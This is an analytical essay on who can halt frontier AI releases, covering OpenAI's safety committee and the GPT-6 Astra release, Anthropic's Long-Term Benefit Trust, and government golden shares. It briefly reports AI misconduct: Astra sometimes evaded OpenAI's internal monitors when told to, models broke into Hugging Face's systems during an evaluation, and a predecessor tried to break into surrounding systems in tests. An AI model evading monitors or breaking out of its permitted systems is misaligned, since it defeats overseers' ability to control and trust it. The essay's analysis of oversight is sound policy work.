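| What if the model is below the threshold? | The advisory group may recommend no further action | The committee can still halt the release |

The memorandum is later than the framework and, unlike it, is an agreement with a state, so the memorandum should prevail where the two conflict. But the framework does not require staff to wait for the committee's approval before a launch. Whether they wait in practice depends on the unpublished contract and on habit.

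Changes to the framework itself follow the same process, in which the advisory group reviews a proposal and leadership decides. Executives can therefore move a threshold or weaken a required safeguard, unless the committee treats the change as a safety practice that needs its approval. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards, through steps that give the committee no assigned role, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

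### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied its Critical level, the highest in the framework. On 7 August 2026, the company warned that Astra might have reached that level, though the finding was preliminary. It paused some internal work and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes an official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the White House of the delay. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI needed the government's consent.

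The warning came soon after a security incident involving other OpenAI models, and the company had already paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. It then resumed smaller projects. On 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had been holding back. On 1 September it announced in a single post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September.

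A committee that waited for the formal finding would have had two days to study it, while starting work at the first warning would have given it almost four weeks, enough time to question staff and ask for more tests. The committee may well have used that time, but OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention it. They also do not name anyone else who approved the release, and describe the conclusions only as what "we" believed.

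On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the test the framework sets for the Safety Advisory Group. If the company followed its own process, the group recommended release, and Altman or someone he designated made the decision. Under the memorandum, the committee should then have approved the release or at least had the chance to refuse it. It is unclear from the three posts whether the committee approved the release, attached conditions or had no objection.

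The decision was difficult. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test that tempted models to break into surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence in case the model's training failed. Someone therefore had to decide that a more dangerous and less transparent model was safe enough to release.

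Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that accompanies the model, adding a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. If the committee had seen only the original wording, it would have read a slightly more reassuring account than the public did a week later.

OpenAI also restricted part of the release by giving Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, though anyone with access to the ordinary version could use Astra. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin explained in a briefing, covered in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that the same abilities could help defenders and make attackers more effective. The committee could have required a limit like this under its power to order mitigation measures,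 but OpenAI does not indicate in its posts whose idea it was.

Whether OpenAI kept its own rule on halting development of Critical models depends on how one reads the rule. The company halted some work, continued other work under new controls, and was still only investigating whether the threshold applied. It could argue that the August controls were the required safeguards, but a critic could reply that OpenAI had published no Critical standard to check them against. An approving committee that gave its own written reasons would have been useful here.

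### Two delays and one break-in

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him recalling two occasions on which "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

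Kolter testified under oath, which gives his account some weight, but OpenAI was defending its governance in the case and stood to benefit from what he said. His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee looks at models before release, which the memorandum would require and the framework does not. No dates, models or reasons are public for the two occasions. They may have come before the October 2025 agreements. Neither can be the Astra delay, which happened three months after he testified.

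The absence of pushback may mean that managers accept the committee's final word, or that the committee has asked only for short delays that managers did not mind. A harder test would be a refusal that badly hurt the company's business, such as holding back a finished model for three months while a competitor launched its own, but there is no public example of one.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures or took part in the decisions that preceded the break-in.

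That advice concerned testing, so a veto over releases would not have changed it. The committee's broader authority over development might have changed it if someone had told its members in June. Board committees meet occasionally and depend on reports, while the people running an evaluation may have to decide within the hour whether to stop it. OpenAI has since given more of this work to software and on-call staff. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20% more computing power. For Astra, the alerts go to people who can stop the work themselves.

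### Staff, shared directors and an ageing framework

Not For Private Gain published its audit just before Astra's release. Its authors work for Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two organisations that campaign on AI. They opposed much of the restructuring, but they rated five of the twenty commitments they examined as met, including the committee's power to halt releases. They presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. They rated the remaining seven as doubtful, partly met or not yet due.

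Their first complaint is about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the authors found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That division of labour makes sense, since a charity doesn't need a second research laboratory, but it leaves the committee with no experts of its own, so it has to rely on the company's employees to help it judge the company's evidence.

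The nonprofit could change this without anyone's permission. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. The nonprofit could ask for a few engineers to rerun safety tests for the committee. If it has not done so, the cause is probably its board's priorities rather than a lack of power. Borrowed engineers would still depend on the company for their careers, so hiring a few people directly would give the committee more independent advice.

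The state of the company's own safety staff matters for the same reason. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. A reorganisation does not necessarily weaken the testing, but the committee has to rely on whoever now does it.

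The second complaint is about the boards' independence. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's own board judges who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board would easily meet the requirement if "independent" meant only that a director is not an employee.

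Overlapping boards have an advantage, because directors who know the company well are harder to mislead. The memorandum also requires shared directors to take yearly training on their separate duties. Directors can learn from this training which duty applies at which meeting, but they will still know what a delay would cost the company. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them means little.

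The audit also criticises the Preparedness Framework, which had gone 17 months without an update and did not reflect the restructuring or the committee's new powers. OpenAI had promised to "review and potentially update" it at least once a year, so a review without changes would have kept that promise. But the company had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI worked out the safeguards as it went along.

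OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It stressed to Axios that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In late September it was still working out what evidence it would require before continuing a major training run, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

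The critics also fear that a weaker document is replacing the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for legal compliance. Unlike the older document, it does not require development to stop at the Critical level or make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds. OpenAI (2026) had already said, when it published the new document, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both claims can be true, since the company may intend to follow the stricter rules while facing legal penalties only for breaking the looser ones.

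### The October 2026 deadlines

OpenAI had two commitments to meet by late October 2026, about a year after the restructuring. It had to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and it had to publish its first annual report on progress towards the mission. It had done neither by September, and it is unclear whether it met either deadline.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed or halted releases, what staff it had and how it had learned of safety incidents. But the memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could publish one that never mentions the committee and still comply.

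The second director matters more because the committee depends heavily on Kolter, its chair. The memorandum bars the chair from the company's board. If Kolter had resigned in September, no other director of the nonprofit would have qualified to replace him. One of them would have had to give up a seat on the company's board, or the nonprofit would have had to recruit someone new. The directors choosing that recruit would all have been directors of the company whose releases the new chair was meant to be able to stop.

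## A trust that chooses the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power than OpenAI's committee, which can refuse a particular release. The trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and they supervise the executives who decide about models. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter call such a body a mission guardian, meaning it can put a company's stated mission above its investors' wishes.

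Since November 2026 the trust has held this power over a listed company. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which a US company files before selling shares to the public, dates from 26 October. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) followed a week later and repeats the cover-page description of the trust's powers word for word. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, the day the registration took effect (Anthropic, 2026), and announced on 20 November that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026).

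### One share and a stated purpose

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust has an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to make sure the company combines profit with its mission, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The lawyers who helped design the trust called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

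Someone still has to hold the trustees to that aim. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, quotes the designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The trustees may therefore one day have to resist the same parties that have a clear right to sue them.

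Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but that status leaves its directors answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this was not enough for the problems it foresaw in developing transformative AI. It wanted directors to have a reason to weigh the public interest when its decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

The trust's power comes from a single share of a special class, Class T. The trust held 1,000 of these shares until Anthropic merged them into one on 17 September 2026. The holder can elect and remove the "Class T directors", who hold a majority of board seats. The share has no claim on profits and no vote on other shareholder business. Its power does not depend on how many other shares exist, so Anthropic could sell 1.127 billion shares to the public without reducing the number of directors the trust elects.

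According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Notice lets the committee object before the vote but gives it no right to refuse. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. With four trustees in office, three votes make a majority, so a trustee who often disagrees with the other three might not be reappointed.

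### From one director to four

The trust began with the right to choose one of five directors. Its designers planned for that number to rise to three of five as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and they expected the trust to reach this majority by 2027. Zinner reports that it has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, which is earlier than expected.

The trust can have the right to fill four seats without having filled all of them. The table shows the board on 7 October 2026, as described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a LessWrong contributor.

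| Seats | Who elected them before the share sale | Who elects them now | Directors on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| 2 | Common shareholders | Shareholders in a general vote | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Investors with preferred shares | Shareholders in a general vote | Yasmin Razavi |

The trust's four seats were all filled only briefly. Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, and Jay Kreps resigned in May. More than four months later, the trustees had not replaced Kreps. His departure left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines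 over a model, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

The trust itself also had an empty seat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
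- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October 2026

### From trustee to model

In its S-1, Anthropic states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees can give advice and choose directors. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release must therefore persuade the executives, persuade the directors to overrule them, or replace the directors.

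The board's control over releases is also loose. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Directors can always step in, but if no rule requires executives to bring them the decision, they have to find out about it and choose to act.

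The time a disagreement would take to affect a release depends mostly on the directors. The estimates below assume that the trustees already know about the problem and that the charter lets the trust elect and remove directors by written consent.

| Situation | What has to happen | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's four directors agree with the trustees | The board meets by telephone and tells the chief executive to wait | One to three days |
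| Some directors refuse, but replacements are ready | The trust removes them, the new directors study the evidence and the board votes | One to two weeks |
| Some directors refuse, and the trustees have no replacements | The trustees search for candidates, check them for conflicts and appoint them before the board votes | Several weeks to several months |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after its first warning about the model. A trust could have acted in that time if it had cooperative directors or a list of willing candidates, but probably not if it had to start a search. The long vacancy after Kreps's resignation suggests that a search can take months, although the trustees may have moved slowly because filling the seat wasn't urgent.

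The trust also needs all four of its directors to vote for a delay if the other three support the chief executive. If one of the four disagrees, perhaps for good reasons, the delay fails four to three. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If that approval does not come during a dispute, the trust could be left with three of six directors.

All of this assumes that the trustees hear about the model in time. As loops explains, the charter requires Anthropic to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of the shares changes hands. An earlier version, analysed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required five calendar days' notice for a transfer of shares with half or more of the voting power. Five days would be enough for cooperative directors to meet, but hardly enough for the trustees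 to replace uncooperative ones. The notice rule for models is still valuable because a transfer of weights is so hard to undo, but it would not cover a model that Anthropic kept for its own researchers.

### The safety policy and the Mythos decision

The trust also has a role in decisions about models under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether a model could go ahead. If they chose to proceed, they first had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust, but the trustees had no right to veto it. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, so both decision-makers were co-founders of the company.

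The chief executive and the officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them. The trust only had to be consulted, so the directors could adopt a lower safety standard even if a trustee objected. The trust's main influence over the standard was again its choice of directors.

Version 3.0, published in 2026, gave the trust slightly more power. Besides its veto in certain special cases, the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to *The Filing* on the blog thesythesis.ai. Such a review would matter most when executives and trustees disagreed, because the trustees would have evidence that the executives had not prepared. Outside the special cases, the trustees can comment on a release but cannot block it.

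The trust's advice seems to have influenced at least one important decision. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The Financial Times reported that trustees had encouraged the restriction. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society.

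The Mythos decision shows that the trustees had influence, but it is weak evidence that they had authority. The founders apparently wanted credit for the restriction. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), they wrote to investors that they had moved more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage, and cited as an example a model they first held back because of its cyber capabilities. If the trustees and the founders agreed from the start, the outcome might have been the same without a trust. If the founders had been leaning towards a wide release, the trustees' advice may have changed their minds, but the founders could have ignored it.

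The trust's authority would become visible only if executives wanted to release a model and the directors it chose stopped them. There is no public example of that, or of the trust removing a director over a decision about a model. Executives may sometimes take the trustees' advice because they know who chooses the board, but that influence would leave no trace.

### Who can change or end the trust

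The trust's designers let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, so that a mistake would not last forever. They made the required majority grow over time, as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Before the share sale, reports put the threshold at 85% of the voting power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength while the details of this override remained secret.

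With an 85% threshold for abolishing the trust, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could save it. This protected the trust against most investors but made its survival depend on who owned the voting shares. A few large investors who disliked the trust would have needed support from nearly everyone else, including the founders and staff, to abolish it.

The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override, according to loops. The company could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities in several classes of shares. But the charter protected only the share, and someone who could replace the trustees or dissolve the trust could decide who casts its vote without touching the share. So loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A separate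 voting agreement was not public either, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

The share sale brought in a new group of voters. Anthropic created Class E shares for its employees, excluding the seven co-founders. These shares have no claim on profits and carry a vote "only on certain limited matters", according to the S-1's cover page. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. The founders received a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the full document, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

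| Decision | Whose votes it takes |
|---|---|
| Elect or remove the four Class T directors | The trust, with a further approval for one seat |
| Elect the other three directors | A majority of the general vote, which the founders' share supplies by itself |
| Appoint a trustee | A majority of the existing trustees, after notice to a board committee |
| Convert the Class T share (September 2026 charter) | The trust and supermajorities of several classes of shares |
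| Overrule the trust | The founders and the employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Release a model | No shareholder vote |

If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to insiders, and founders and employees could use it without any support from public investors. Class A shares, which are on sale to the public, carry the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, carry no general vote. If Anthropic had applied the old 85% threshold to the new general vote, the founders would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it.

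The cover page does not give the percentage needed to change the trust or the majority of employees' votes required. It also does not indicate whether "overruling" would mean reversing one decision, replacing the trustees or ending the trust. These details affect how safe the trust is. For example, if a bare majority of Class E votes were enough, the founders would have to persuade just over half the staff, whereas a two-thirds requirement would let a minority of employees protect the trust.

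Employees could be good guardians because many understand the models better than any trustee does, and some joined Anthropic for its mission. But the executives they would have to vote against also decide their pay and promotion. OpenAI's staff revolted in support of Sam Altman after the board dismissed him in November 2023. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees' votes could let the founders overrule the trust.

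### Arguments over the design

The clearest advantage of the design is that the trustees have no stake in Anthropic's profits. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, delaying it for a month would cost Anthropic almost $570 million in revenue. The trustees would lose none of that money, but executives and employees who own shares might be worse off.

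Critics reply that people can be independent of a company's profits without being independent of the people who run it. Stokel-Walker notes that the founders helped select the first trustees, who then chose their successors. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A group that picks its own members can also end up with people who think alike, and outsiders have no simple way to correct this.

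Turnover has weakened the founders' influence, since Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Any other way of choosing trustees would have its own bias. Investors would probably choose people who cared about returns, and executives might choose people who trusted executives. A government could pick trustees with more public legitimacy, but it might also want a say in how the company served its military or its political allies. Letting trustees choose new trustees is easier to defend if the public can see how they do it, which is a good reason to publish the trust agreement.

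Supporters also value the trust's limited role. Part-time trustees would manage an AI company poorly, and they would be tempted to interfere in ordinary products if they had the power. Choosing directors lets them influence the company for years through people who have the time and legal authority to supervise it. If they choose well, they may never need to confront the executives.

This limited role also makes the trust slow. Threatening to replace the board can work faster than replacing it, but only if the executives believe the threat. The trustees could make it more believable by keeping a list of vetted candidates and filling vacancies quickly. They could also ask candidates what evidence they would want to see before approving a dangerous model.

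The trust has proved durable so far. Its share has no expiry date, and it kept its four seats through a sale that, by Zinner's figures, raised about $117 billion for the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the founders' special share will then lapse. The trust's weakness is that executives and their staff can overrule it, so executives may not take its objections seriously in the dispute where they matter most.

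Yet a trust that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because its members might lose touch with the technology, come under the influence of a rival or a government, or misjudge a risk. Allowing two groups to overrule the trustees if both agree is a reasonable protection, provided that the groups decide independently. Founders and their employees may not be independent enough of each other. An outside body with a vote on the override would be a better check on both the trustees and the founders.

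In the S-1, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends the trust to have, but the four trustees in place in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The directors it has chosen are mainly experienced business leaders who, like the trustees, would have to rely on others to judge whether a test of a model's abilities was sound.

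The trust once had such a specialist in Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) who was one of its first trustees. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. His appointment appears to give OpenAI the second separate director it had promised the attorneys general.

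Trustees can choose good directors without running safety tests, and they can ask outside experts to explain the results. Stubbs has long experience of weighing technical evidence for the government. But trustees who have not worked on AI safety will find it harder to recognise when an expert's explanation is incomplete. One of the trust's five seats was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and the trustees could give it to an AI safety researcher after notifying a committee of the board.

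## Golden shares

The holder of a golden share can block certain decisions, listed in the company's charter, even if the directors support them. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, can stop a release only through directors, who may disagree with them.

British governments popularised golden shares in the 1980s, when they sold state-owned companies but wanted to keep a say over matters such as takeovers. As of early December 2026, no leading American AI company appears to have issued one to a government. The US government does hold one in a steelmaker, which gives some idea of how a president might use one in an AI company.

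### One share and a list of decisions

A golden share is easy to confuse with other ways of controlling a company.

| Source of power | What the holder can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | Block the decisions on a list | Cannot touch anything off the list or order the company to act |
| Supervoting shares | Win general shareholder votes | Shareholders rarely vote on products |
| Director-electing share | Choose some or all directors | The directors may disagree with the holder |
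| Regulation | Forbid or require conduct and punish breaches | Needs a law that covers the conduct |

One share can combine several of these powers. OpenAI's Class N shares, for example, let their holder elect directors and veto a sale of the business, but not veto the release of a model.

A Delaware company normally creates a golden share by amending its charter, which takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote. The amendment lists what the company must not do without the holder's written consent. It also has to stop the other shareholders from removing the list, for example by merging the company into an empty shell whose charter has no golden share. US Steel's charter therefore forbids the listed acts "either directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", as quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998),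 the Delaware Supreme Court relied on similar words to let preferred shareholders vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights.

The charter can also make a forbidden act legally void, which is the main difference from regulation. The law firm Cravath explains in *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025) that the US government usually enforces a security agreement with a company by seeking penalties after a breach. As a shareholder with a veto, the government takes part in the company's decision.

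### Britain's airports and European law

The British government typically kept a special share with a face value of £1. In several companies, the articles of association (the British equivalent of a charter) also barred anyone else from owning more than 15% of the voting shares. Ministers did not always use this protection. Their share in the carmaker Jaguar was due to last until the end of 1990, but they waived it in October 1989 and Ford bought the company. Managers who had counted on the share to keep Jaguar independent could not stop the waiver.

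BAA, which owned Heathrow and other airports, had a similar arrangement after its privatisation in 1987. Besides the 15% cap, it needed the government's consent to dispose of certain airports or wind itself up. The European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice, arguing that these rules deterred investors from other member states. Britain replied that the rules were ordinary company law and applied equally to investors of every nationality. In 2003 the court ruled against Britain, because the state had used BAA's articles of association to restrict the free movement of capital. Britain gave up its golden share, and a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

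In 2002 the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The minister had to object within a fixed time and on grounds tied to the country's energy supply, and a court could review the objection. A French golden share in Mistral, the Paris AI company, would be legally safer if it followed the Belgian model. A general right to approve whatever Mistral released would look more like the BAA share, which the court rejected.

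### The president's share in US Steel

The United States obtained its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January on national security grounds. President Trump's order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025), kept the ban in place unless the companies signed a national security agreement and continued to comply with it. Nippon Steel could therefore, in principle, lose US Steel if it violated the government's rights under the share.

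*Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists the terms of the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel. The government can appoint and remove one independent director. It can block cuts to Nippon Steel's promised investment, a change to U.S. Steel's name or headquarters, a transfer of jobs or production abroad, major purchases of American competitors and some plant closures. It receives no dividends, has no other votes and cannot transfer the share. The share is perpetual, but some of the vetoes expire. According to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), the protection for the Granite City plant in Illinois runs through 2027 and the protection for employees' base pay runs through 2030.

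US Steel's charter gives the veto to Trump by name. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that the charter requires the written consent of Trump or his representative while he is president. The power passes to federal agencies only after he leaves office. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump wrote that he held the share, gave the veto powers to one Commerce Department official and appointed another as the director. Both serve only while they work for the government and Trump does not "direct otherwise", so an official who used the veto against his wishes would probably soon lose it.

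The veto had its first test within three months. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, where about 800 people worked. It reversed the decision later that month. The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to TTNews (2025). Because the company gave in, nobody had to decide whether ending slab processing counted as closing or idling a plant. A holder who can credibly threaten a veto may therefore have more power than the charter grants.

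The share has had less obvious effects on the company's relations with its workers. During contract talks in 2026, labour scholars quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) thought the share's vetoes could help the union, since they already protected some jobs. But US Steel could still move work to non-union plants in the United States, which had been one of the union's main fears. One scholar called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president without a firm commitment to unions. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that it had put Trump in a difficult position. In November the union and US Steel reached a tentative agreement covering more than 10,000 workers, with $4.5 billion of investment at unionised sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel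 on new contract* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the share helped the union get these terms.

### One per cent of ByteDance's Chinese business

China's government holds very small stakes in internet companies. These are often called golden shares, although unlike most golden shares they have some economic value. In April 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a Chinese unit of TikTok's owner. It also gained one of the unit's three board seats, which went to an official with experience at the country's internet regulator. State funds have bought similar stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba.

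A 1% shareholder or one director in three can be outvoted, so any veto must come from the unit's articles of association or a private agreement. Press reports describe state directors as having a say over content, but the full terms are not public. The effect of the stakes is hard to isolate because the Chinese government can already fine an internet company or order its apps off the market. A board seat probably also gives the government early information and a chance to object before a dispute begins.

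The stake is in a unit that holds licences for Chinese services, and ByteDance has said that it does not affect TikTok abroad. ByteDance also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular AI assistants, so the stake may be the nearest thing to a state golden share in a leading AI developer. There is no public evidence that the stake lets the state director veto a model.

### A foundation's veto over a sale

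Some private companies use golden shares to protect their purpose. In steward-owned companies, the people who run the business hold nearly all the votes but cannot sell the company for their own gain. An outside foundation often holds a golden share with about 1% of the votes and a veto over a sale or any change to these rules. The search engine Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, adopted this structure in 2018 with the Purpose Foundation.

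The foundation rarely has to intervene, because owners seldom try to sell a company or rewrite its purpose. When it does, it needs a lawyer more than it needs engineers. A foundation with a veto over AI releases would have to judge several models a year, each with hundreds of pages of test results, and would need its own experts who were free to disagree with the company's experts.

### Government stakes in AI companies

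Most recent American proposals would give the government a share of AI companies' profits, with or without votes. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% of certain AI companies' stock, paid in shares to a public fund that would have voting rights and board seats (Fortune, 2026). *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes a plan to pay the government in a company's existing classes of shares, which would give the Treasury income but no special veto.

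In talks with the Trump administration, Sam Altman suggested that the government take 5% of OpenAI and similar stakes in Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic did not seem to have made a similar offer. No public record shows that OpenAI has issued the shares. The government has made similar deals with other companies, including one for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel.

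R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses "golden share" for a partial equity stake of this kind, but such a stake creates different incentives from a golden share with no economic value. Suppose the government owned 5% of a company worth $3 trillion. If delaying a dangerous model reduced the company's value by 2%, the government's $150 billion stake would lose $3 billion. The holder of a golden share with no economic value would have no such loss. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) likewise says that OpenAI's offer would give the government a vested interest when it weighed limits on a release.

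The government has already delayed a model without owning any shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without prior approval. A golden share would turn such requests into a right with written terms. It would not necessarily restrain the government, which could still make informal requests about anything those terms left out.

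### A model clause and four tests

The simplest golden share for an AI company would contain one restriction: the company shall not release a model above threshold X without the holder's written consent. That wording fails in four situations.

If consent is required only for release, the company can use a model above the threshold internally to design the next one without asking for consent. Requiring consent for use instead would close this gap, but it might also stop engineers from running safety tests. The US Steel golden share addresses a similar problem by allowing the company to idle plants temporarily for safety work and upgrades. An AI clause could exempt testing in a secure environment, provided that the company did not use the model's work for anything else.

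The company could copy the weights to a subsidiary, which then releases the model. A charter binds the company that adopted it, and a subsidiary is a separate legal person, so the company could argue that it had not released the model itself. The clause should therefore require consent before any transfer of weights and oblige the company to prevent its subsidiaries from releasing the model. Adding a matching share in each subsidiary that holds weights would be safer still. The stake in ByteDance's Chinese unit has the opposite weakness, because rights in one subsidiary do not automatically extend to the rest of the group.

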